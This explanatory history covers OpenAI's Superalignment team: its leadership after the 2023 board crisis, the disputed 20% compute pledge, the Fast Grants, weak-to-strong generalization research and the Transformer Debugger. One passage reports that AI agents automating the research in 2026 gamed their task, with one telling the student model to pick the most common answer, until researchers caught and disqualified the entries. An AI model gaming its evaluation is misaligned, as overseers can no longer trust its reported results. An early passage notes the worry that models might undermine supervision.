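# OpenAI's Superalignment team in early 2024, after the board crisis

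## Who ran the Superalignment team after November 2023, and what did it have to work with?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the name Superalignment for the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans do what humans intend, and for the research team it set up in July 2023 to solve that problem. The team's last period of work, from January to March 2024, came just after OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the team's two leaders had voted for the removal. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

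The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already headed its alignment research. In the team's founding announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, could arrive within the decade, and that OpenAI had no way to steer or control it. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, with enough evidence and argument to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety.

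At the time, OpenAI relied mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict those picks, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. The weakness of this method is that people may be unable to judge the answers. Someone who cannot follow a long computer program cannot tell whether it is correct or only looks correct, so training ends up rewarding programs for looking correct. Leike and Sutskever expected that people would be unable to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They added in a footnote that other assumptions might also fail, such as that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

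They planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and let it do much of the work. People may be unable to check a superintelligence, but they have a better chance of checking a system about as capable as themselves. If that system does sound alignment research, OpenAI can run it on vast amounts of compute (processor time for training and running models) and use the results to align successively more capable systems.

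To get the first automated researcher right, the team would need to use AI to help people judge AI work that they cannot judge well alone, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, a model might point to the line where another model's program goes wrong, so that a person has only that line to check. The team also wanted to understand how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. It would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

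Much of this continued the earlier work of Leike's group. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), the earlier alignment team had worked on human feedback, AI that assists human evaluation and AI that does alignment research, and Leike said that most of its members had joined the new team. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, that about 25 people remained on the team at the end.

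Outside commentators in 2023 tended to judge the team's resources separately from its plan. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, for example, called the compute and the new team a "real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", but expressed deep skepticism that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Both the team's leaders and its compute turned out to be less secure than they had looked that July.

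### Sutskever after the crisis

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Its stated reason, quoted in HCAMag's *'Super caught off guard'*, was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The vote was 4-0, according to the California news site Piedmont Exedra (2026). Mollman (2023), in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*, reported the next day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would stand in as chief executive. The board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to the entire staff, and about 95% of employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Hetzner and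 Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported on 20 November that Sutskever deeply regretted his role. Within five days of the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again and Sutskever was leaving the board.

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI, but his role there was unclear for the next six months. In a statement on his own return, Altman wrote that he harbored "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and hoped to continue their working relationship. That was starting to look doubtful by 8 December, when Business Insider described Sutskever as in a state of limbo and "invisible" at the company, as reported by Fortune (2023). Elon Musk, another OpenAI cofounder, was by then publicly suggesting that Sutskever join Musk's own AI company, xAI.

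The following week the Superalignment team published its first paper, on using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Gizmodo noted that Sutskever was listed among the paper's lead authors but not on the accompanying blog post, and described his role at the company as unclear. A few days later SiliconANGLE (2023) still named him and Leike as the team's leaders. Neither detail is strong evidence of his role at that point, because a paper published in mid-December mostly reports work from the months before, when Sutskever was still working there.

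When asked about Sutskever at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman told Axios that there was no update on his return to a senior role and that he "isn't sure on the exact status" of Sutskever's employment. Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024) called the admission surprising, and it is, since Sutskever was a cofounder and, on paper, co-led a team that OpenAI had presented as vital. Altman may have been protecting a private negotiation, but his answer suggests that Sutskever was not running the team week to week. Axios also wrote that Sutskever had resigned, but he had only given up his board seat and did not formally leave the company until May. VentureBeat, in its own article about Altman at Davos, again described Sutskever's role as unclear.

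Public comments about Sutskever in March were warmer but added little information. The outside review of the firing ended that month, and Altman regained the board seat he had lost in November. By then, Sutskever's absence had become a running joke. People who follow AI often asked "What did Ilya see?", Fortune (2024) recalled, suggesting that some alarming discovery had prompted the vote against Altman. When the podcaster Lex Fridman raised the speculation in an interview, Altman laughed it off. He said he loved and respected Sutskever, and Benzinga quoted him as saying, "I really hope we work together for certainly the rest of my career." His answer did not establish whether Sutskever was doing any work at the time.

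By May, there were conflicting accounts of whether Sutskever had continued to co-lead the Superalignment team. Kahn mentions reports that he had done so remotely, but people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, had no access to the team's research and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving (23 November).

The second account is better supported. It fits the "limbo" story of December and Altman's answer in January. It also fits the reports Semafor collected from other outlets when Sutskever left, which said that nobody had seen him in the office since the failed removal and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research, had taken over his responsibilities. Some doubt remains because Kahn's sources were anonymous and Kahn does not say how many of them spoke about this. Sutskever may also have kept the title of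 co-leader, which would explain how the other account started. But in practice Leike was running the team alone from late November.

Sutskever testified about the team on 11 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others. He said it had been doing "the most important work for the long term", as Piedmont Exedra reported, and described its subject as the technical means to keep "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe. His testimony is good evidence of how he regarded the project, but it doesn't establish what he did for it after the crisis.

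Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covered Sutskever's testimony that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. His report to the other board members also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area. Fortune (2026) noted that the report also described Altman as setting executives against one another. Sutskever said he later supported Altman's return because he feared that the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and he called that support "a Hail Mary". By this account, he changed his mind about the consequences of firing Altman, but nothing in it suggests that he had come to trust Altman again, which makes his absence afterwards easier to understand.

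### The 20% pledge

According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its share of compute. In theory the team should not have needed an advocate, because OpenAI had publicly promised in the team's founding announcement to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment.

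The words "to date" mean that the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out and wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of all its compute, growing as the company grows. If, for illustration, OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fixed amount equal to 20% of the total in the first year would be 10% in the second and only 2.5% in the fourth.

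Even with the base fixed, OpenAI did not specify the rate. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20%, and gave some possible readings: 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. To compare these readings, suppose the compute secured by July 2023 supplies 100 units of processor time a year. The last column gives the amount due over the roughly ten months the team existed, assuming an even pace within each year.

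| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due in the first ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| Most of it in year four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | under 2 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would have received four times as much compute in total as under either of the other two. Over the team's actual lifetime, it would have received about ten times as much as under the back-loaded reading. Kahn's source offered the "1% or 2%" figure as an example of how loosely one could read the promise, not as a measurement of what the team received.

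OpenAI also promised the compute to a problem, and not strictly to the Superalignment team. The announcement called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to putting them into deployed products. On a generous reading of the pledge, OpenAI could therefore have counted processor time that other groups spent on related work. Still, the people closest to the pledge seem to have understood it as large. AIwire reported that Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

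In practice, the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget. The company reassessed each group's allocation every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, which was access to graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) beyond their group's allocation. Flex compute is important in research because an experiment that goes well early in a quarter often calls for a larger one right away. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others took part in the decisions, including Murati, who had returned to her role as chief technology officer.

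Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Five said its access to compute got worse after the November crisis, which fits Leike's statement on resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

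The two accounts point to different causes. If the trouble began in November, the likely explanation is that the team had lost Sutskever as its protector, and perhaps that its other leader now had to bargain with executives whose chief he had tried to remove. If it began in July, OpenAI was underfunding the team even while Sutskever was chief scientist and on the board. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can exist from the start and still get worse. That is probably the best guess, though five people say it got worse and only one says it was there from the start. The team also faced ordinary competition for chips. Altman told Axios in January 2024 that his top priority was launching the next big model, and OpenAI had an obvious use for every spare GPU in doing so.

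The compilation *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch, whose source on the team said that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for compute and that this blocked its work. This gives Kahn's reporting some support, but the same anonymous person may have spoken to both outlets. Kahn's sources said they withheld their names because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company or both. Those reasons are understandable, but the anonymity prevents outsiders from checking who was in a position to see the budget.

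If these sources are right, OpenAI broke its promise on the reading of 20% each year, but their evidence doesn't settle the question on the other readings. A team receiving 4% of the July 2023 compute would be far short of 20% but only slightly behind a schedule of 5% a year. A team receiving 2% would be exactly on the back-loaded schedule. The wording allowed OpenAI to meet its commitment while giving the team almost nothing for three years, which is strange, especially since it closed the team in the first year. According to Kahn, OpenAI never told the team which version it meant.

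OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment, but his article quotes a post that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in response to Leike's criticism. In the quoted passages, they thanked Leike, said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and argued for rigorous testing and close feedback on models as OpenAI built them. They did not give a figure there for the team's compute or explain how OpenAI had counted the 20%.

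The shortage did not stop all research. The team had finished its December paper, and it released more work in the new year. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage hurt the team's more ambitious plans. This was a serious setback for a project whose whole strategy was to build an automated researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

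## What were the Superalignment Fast Grants, and what did they fund?

On 14 December 2023 OpenAI launched the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program to fund outside research on aligning superhuman AI. The Superalignment team had this money to give away even as it struggled to get compute. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was OpenAI's partner in the program, but OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how the two would split the cost.

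Through the Superalignment Fast Grants, OpenAI offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI took applications until 18 February 2024 and promised to respond within four weeks of the deadline.

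According to OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, a page of answers for applicants, grantees had to send the company a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI hoped to pay the students their compute money directly, so that their universities would not control how they used it. It also planned to invite grantees to a shared Slack workspace and to office hours with its own researchers.

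Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI dismissed the following spring, did much to set up the program. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his website For Our Posterity, he wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support. OpenAI also lists him first among the contributors.

OpenAI had changed the plan late. In a talk on 9 December, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, another member of the team, promised $7 million in grants and over $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the team's first paper. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants. This probably helped newcomers, since a prize only helps people who can already afford to do the research.

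### Weak-to-strong generalization

More than half of the grants went to projects on weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of that first paper. In 2023 nobody could directly test how well people would supervise a broadly superhuman model, because none existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model supervise a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model. All their models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much compute in its initial training as the smallest.

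For each task, they first trained the small model (the teacher) on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained the large model (the student) on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best performance it could reach (the ceiling). They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

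PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0. Since PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how accurate the student is. Scores of 88%, 89% and 90% would also give a PGR of 50%.

A student may be able to beat its teacher because a large model has often picked up the relevant knowledge from the text it was first trained on. It may need the labels only to indicate which task to do, and flawed labels can be good enough for that. Still, it is not obvious that the student should do better, because training rewards it for reproducing the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, and with unlimited data it should end up copying them perfectly.

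In practice, students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR from plain training on the teacher's labels | PGR with the best simple fix |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers; can exceed 40% when teacher and student are close in size | higher, especially for larger students |
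| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | about 10 to 20 points higher |

For the language tasks, the fix was to let the student trust itself more. Ordinary training penalizes the student for every departure from the teacher's label. Burns and colleagues blended that penalty with a second one:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the teacher's label) + α × (distance from the student's own firm guess)

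The student's firm guess is its current prediction rounded to a definite answer. A larger α reduces the penalty on a confident student for disagreeing with its teacher. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

In chess, the best fix was to use the small model to train a slightly larger one, then use that one to train a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This barely helped on the language tasks and didn't help at all with ChatGPT preferences. For the preferences, it worked better to train the larger model first on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred.

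The preference task has the worst results and is the closest to alignment, since RLHF relies on such predictions. OpenAI announced in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) that a model at the level of GPT-2 could "elicit most of GPT‑4's capabilities", which is fair for the language tasks but not for chess or preferences. Burns and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself, where they presented their methods as proofs of concept and concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

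They also explained one way their analogy differed from the real problem. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The students in the experiments had no such practice imitating small models, and larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a much bigger danger with real superhuman systems than these results suggest.

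A second problem is that people had already written about many of the test tasks online, so the students had probably seen similar ones in training. Superhuman knowledge may not appear in any human text, and could be harder to draw out. At Burns's talk, an audience member asked whether the student would do better if it ignored the teacher. Burns conceded that asking for the answer directly was competitive for the largest models, though not for smaller ones. In the paper's experiment with image models, the student beat its teacher even though its initial training included no classification labels, which is some evidence against the worry about prior exposure.

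Another audience member pointed out that the experimenters knew the right answers, while people supervising a superhuman model would not. Burns called this an excellent question and left most of it to future work. One idea was to check whether very different students could fit the same labels equally well. If they could, nobody should trust any one of them.

The topic suited the grants. Burns told his audience that the experiments needed little compute and no background in alignment, and that he thought others could do much better than the team had. He and Pavel Izmailov presented the work again at OpenAI's *Virtual Event* (2024) on 22 February, four days after applications closed.

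### Who got the money

Leike announced the results on 10 April 2024. OpenAI had received about 2,700 applications and funded 50 of them, or fewer than 2%, for a total of $9,895,000. The median grant was $150,000, the same as a student fellowship, and the largest was $500,000, a quarter of the advertised maximum of $2 million.

| Type of grantee | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 22 | $5.7 million |
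| Graduate students | 25 | $3.6 million |
| Individuals | 2 | $295,000 |
| Nonprofits | 1 | $250,000 |

Twenty-six grants, worth $5.2 million, involved weak-to-strong generalization. Research into what happens inside models came next, with nine grants ($1.9 million) for "top-down" approaches, which start from a model's overall behavior, and six ($1.2 million) for "mechanistic" ones, which start from its parts. Smaller sums went to subjects such as adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail). Some projects counted towards more than one area.

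OpenAI had promised to answer applicants within four weeks of the deadline, by 17 March. Leike's announcement came more than three weeks after that, though some applicants may have heard earlier. The delay is not very surprising, because OpenAI would have had to judge nearly 100 applications a day to keep its promise, a lot for such a small team.

There is no public account of whether OpenAI paid every grant in full after it dissolved the team in May. At least one project continued. *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), a press release of 18 September, announced an award to Yu Meng, an assistant professor at the University of Virginia. In 2025 the university's engineering school still described one of his projects as supported by a Superalignment Fast Grant. This suggests that OpenAI did not cancel the awards when it dissolved the team, but neither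 page shows when the money arrived.

It is also unclear what happened to the office hours, which depended on OpenAI researchers who were leaving or moving to other groups. OpenAI had hoped to continue the fellowship beyond its first year, but there is no sign of a second round. OpenAI's next large grant for outside alignment research came in 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund with several other backers.

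### What came of the research

Papers are hard to trace back to the grants, but at least one, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), credits the program with part of its funding. Lang and colleagues asked when a student model will correct its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher labels one film review wrongly but labels many similar reviews correctly. A student that treats similar reviews alike can't copy the mistake without getting some of the others wrong too, so training pushes it to disagree with the teacher on that review. They turned this intuition into a mathematical bound on the student's error and gave evidence that the bound's conditions hold on real data. The paper came out in May 2024, only weeks after Leike announced the awards, so the grant can't have paid for much of the work.

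Other researchers built on this theory. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) identifies a helpful kind of training example, which contains both an easy clue that the teacher can use and a harder clue that only the student can learn. The teacher uses the easy clue to label the example correctly, and the student learns the harder clue from that label. The student can then use the harder clue on examples where the easy one is missing. The more examples with both clues there are (the data's "overlap density"), the more the student can improve on its teacher.

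*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reported less encouraging results. In its experiments, plain training left the student limited by the teacher's accuracy, because the student learned to copy the teacher's mistakes. This seems to contradict Burns and colleagues, but both results can be explained by Lang and colleagues' account, in which a student improves on its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are hard to copy, which depends on the models and the data. If that account is right, the first breakdown in the analogy is the serious one, since human mistakes may be very easy for a superhuman model to copy.

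The simple fixes have had mixed success. The research group EleutherAI tested a range of follow-up methods, and only a version of the confidence fix showed possible signs of helping consistently. The 2024 transfer-learning paper proposed having the strong model refine the weak labels before training on them. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that refinement also leaves a gap that better methods could close. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, attributes the main limits to the quality of the teacher and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. Burns and colleagues had found in 2023 that students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as training continued.

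By 2026 AI systems were doing this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR for a pair of small open models, on a task much like predicting ChatGPT preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached 23%. The agents reached 97% within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The paper's authors include Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the 2023 paper and had since moved to Anthropic. The project looks a lot like the automated alignment researcher that the Superalignment team had planned to build.

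Some of this success carried over to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and told the student to pick it without using the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

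The 97% is impressive, but the original problem is further from solved than it suggests. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct labels, and nobody supervising a superhuman model would have such a server. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

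The agents' ideas have also not yet worked on a large commercial model. When the researchers tried one on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic described the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, which had scored 78% on the small models. They suspect the trial failed because their way of drawing out the large model's own judgments was too crude, and they had not yet tried richer ones.

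## What was the Transformer Debugger, and how did it work?

On 11 and 12 March 2024, the Superalignment team released the Transformer Debugger, a tool it had built for its own research into why a small language model gives one output rather than another. This research is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, which the grants had also funded.

A transformer is the kind of network behind ChatGPT and most other language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which process each token separately. The neurons sit in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Heads and neurons add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and the model predicts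 the next token from the final total. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a particular behavior.

According to the tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a user might ask why the model outputs token A instead of token B, or why attention head H attends to (draws information from) token T. The debugger finds the parts that contribute to the behavior, shows an automatically written explanation of what activates each one, and traces the connections between them. Users can also switch off a part and see how the output changes, which researchers call ablation, without writing any code. The release had four parts:

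- a neuron viewer, the web app that hosts the debugger and has pages on individual parts of the model;
- an activation server, which runs the model and sends data on its internal activity to the viewer;
- a simple code library for running GPT-2 models and recording what happens inside them;
- datasets of the text passages that activate each part most strongly.

OpenAI credited eleven people for the tool: Joshua Achiam, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata, Tom Dupré la Tour, Leo Gao, Jan Leike, Dan Mossing, William Saunders, Henk Tillman, Jeff Wu and Catherine Yeh. Saunders had managed the group of four behind it but left a month before its release, according to *William S's Shortform*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

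### Automated interpretability

The debugger's written explanations come from a method developed in May 2023, two months before OpenAI set up the Superalignment team. Eight of the debugger's eleven contributors had helped develop that method. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model.

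According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, the researchers first showed GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, a number for how strongly it responds. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then simulated the neuron by estimating its activations on a text from the explanation alone. The explanation's score measures how well those estimates match the real activations. Suppose the explanation is "words about weather". The simulation will give high values to "rain" and "storm", but if the neuron also responds strongly to "Tuesday", the simulation will miss that and the score will fall.

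OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 of the model's neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. More capable models wrote better explanations on average, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. The improvement was encouraging for a team that wanted to automate alignment research.

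Even a high score can be misleading. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recall a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored well despite being far too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident. Interventions on the neurons also gave little or no evidence that they had the causal role the explanations implied.

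OpenAI had acknowledged a related limitation of the explanations, which cover what activates a neuron but not what the neuron does next. A neuron that responds to periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. The debugger partly addresses this by letting users ablate the neuron and see which predictions change, a measurement that doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

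The debugger's scoring, however, was worse than the 2023 version's. The original simulator needed the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in its own prompt, and OpenAI's relevant production models no longer provided them. According to the documentation page *Activation Server*, the new default simulator had the model write out its estimates as text, which was much slower and often failed. When it failed, the simulator recorded every activation as zero.

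### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are hard to explain partly because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. This is likely because models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*. The debugger therefore offered latents as an alternative to neurons. Latents are the features produced by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a few active features out of many.

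Let x be the list of numbers at some point in the model for one token. The standard sparse autoencoder of the time had an encoder, which turns x into latent activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are grids of learned weights, and the b terms are learned offsets. ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. Each active latent then adds its own pattern of numbers to the reconstruction. Training minimizes this loss:

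loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one. The other term is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a chosen number λ. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

In GPT-2 small, x has 768 numbers, and z might have 32,768. In an invented example, an autoencoder might activate only 30 latents for the word "Paris", including one for French cities and one for capitals. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) gives the reason for hoping that people can understand such latents: only a small fraction of all concepts is relevant in any given context, so a code with few active features may fit those concepts better than neurons do. This is only a hope, because the loss doesn't reward latents for being understandable.

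Debugger users could switch between neurons and MLP latents with a button, and between attention heads and attention latents with another.

### Why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary"

The team's demonstration videos used the debugger on a problem that other researchers had already examined in detail. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, discard any that appears twice and output the one left.

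The investigation starts by comparing the scores of the two names. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If Mary's logit exceeds John's by d, Mary is e^d times as probable. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because the right name had to outscore every other token, not just the wrong name.

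Next, the user looks for the heads that contribute most to the gap. Every part adds its result to the residual stream, so the user can estimate how much each one directly raises Mary's score relative to John's. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, numbered from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. The heads in this table are real, but the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Part of the model | Direct contribution to the gap (illustrative) |
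|---|---|
| Head 9.9 | +1.4 |
| Head 9.6 | +1.1 |
| Head 10.0 | +0.6 |
| Head 10.7 | −0.9 |
| Everything else | +1.3 |
| Total | 3.5 |

Wang and colleagues found the three helpful heads by replacing each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, then measuring how far the gap fell. These heads attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name mover heads. Head 10.7 instead lowers the score of the name it attends to. The researchers speculate that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes.

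The user can then ablate head 9.9 and run the sentence again. Suppose Mary's score falls from 16.0 to 15.3 and John's from 12.5 to 12.4 (also invented numbers). The gap shrinks from 3.5 to 2.9, and Mary is now about 18 times as probable as John, down from 33. The head clearly matters, but ablating it reduced the gap by only 0.6, even though it had been contributing 1.4.

Something similar happened in the real model when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. The gap fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They guessed that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the model. Ablation alone can therefore make an important head look almost useless, so it helps to check the head's direct contribution as well.

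To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, Wang and colleagues worked backwards and found four heads in earlier layers that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Those heads rely on others that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads.

If the model works by discarding repeated names, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not increase these errors. But the account is incomplete. The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the gap, yet when some sets of heads were removed from both the circuit and the full model, their gaps differed by as much as 3.09.

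The example suited a demonstration because viewers could compare the debugger's findings with a published answer. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that the tool could uncover an unknown circuit. Leike described the debugger modestly, as an early-stage research tool and, as quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool*, "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually". InfoQ called the release a significant step towards transparency in AI, which seems generous for software that came with support only for GPT-2 models, then five years old. The project attracted over 4,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, but Ecosyste.ms's record from spring 2025 dates the last code change to 4 June 2024, less than three months after the release.

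### Scaling up to GPT-4

Two days after that last change, OpenAI published the work by Gao and colleagues, who had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's internal states. The paper credits the work to the Superalignment Interpretability team.

To make this work, they changed how the autoencoder keeps its latents sparse. The λ penalty discourages large activations as well as numerous ones, so it shrinks even the useful ones towards zero. Gao and colleagues dropped it and simply kept the k largest latents for each token:

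z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. Some latents also stop activating during training and never recover, and without intervention these dead latents could make up as much as 90% of the total. The researchers cut the share to 7% in the largest autoencoder by starting the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and by training dead latents to account for some of the remaining error.

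The autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-4's internal state left a lot out. When researchers substituted it for the original, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which is less informative because its baseline is a model whose internal state has been set to zero. That does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

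Many latents still had no clear meaning, especially in GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of latents. It also noted that finding features at one point in a model doesn't show how the model computes them or uses them later, which is what the debugger was built to investigate. Outsiders could browse GPT-4's latents but not trace circuits through them, because OpenAI released the autoencoders only for GPT-2 small. Those autoencoders are still available on Neuronpedia, an interpretability site, as its *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* shows.

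### Later tools and criticism

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for tracing circuits in larger models. The library draws attribution graphs, which map the features that influenced one another on the way to a particular output. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version. Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, had helped design the debugger's explanation simulator.

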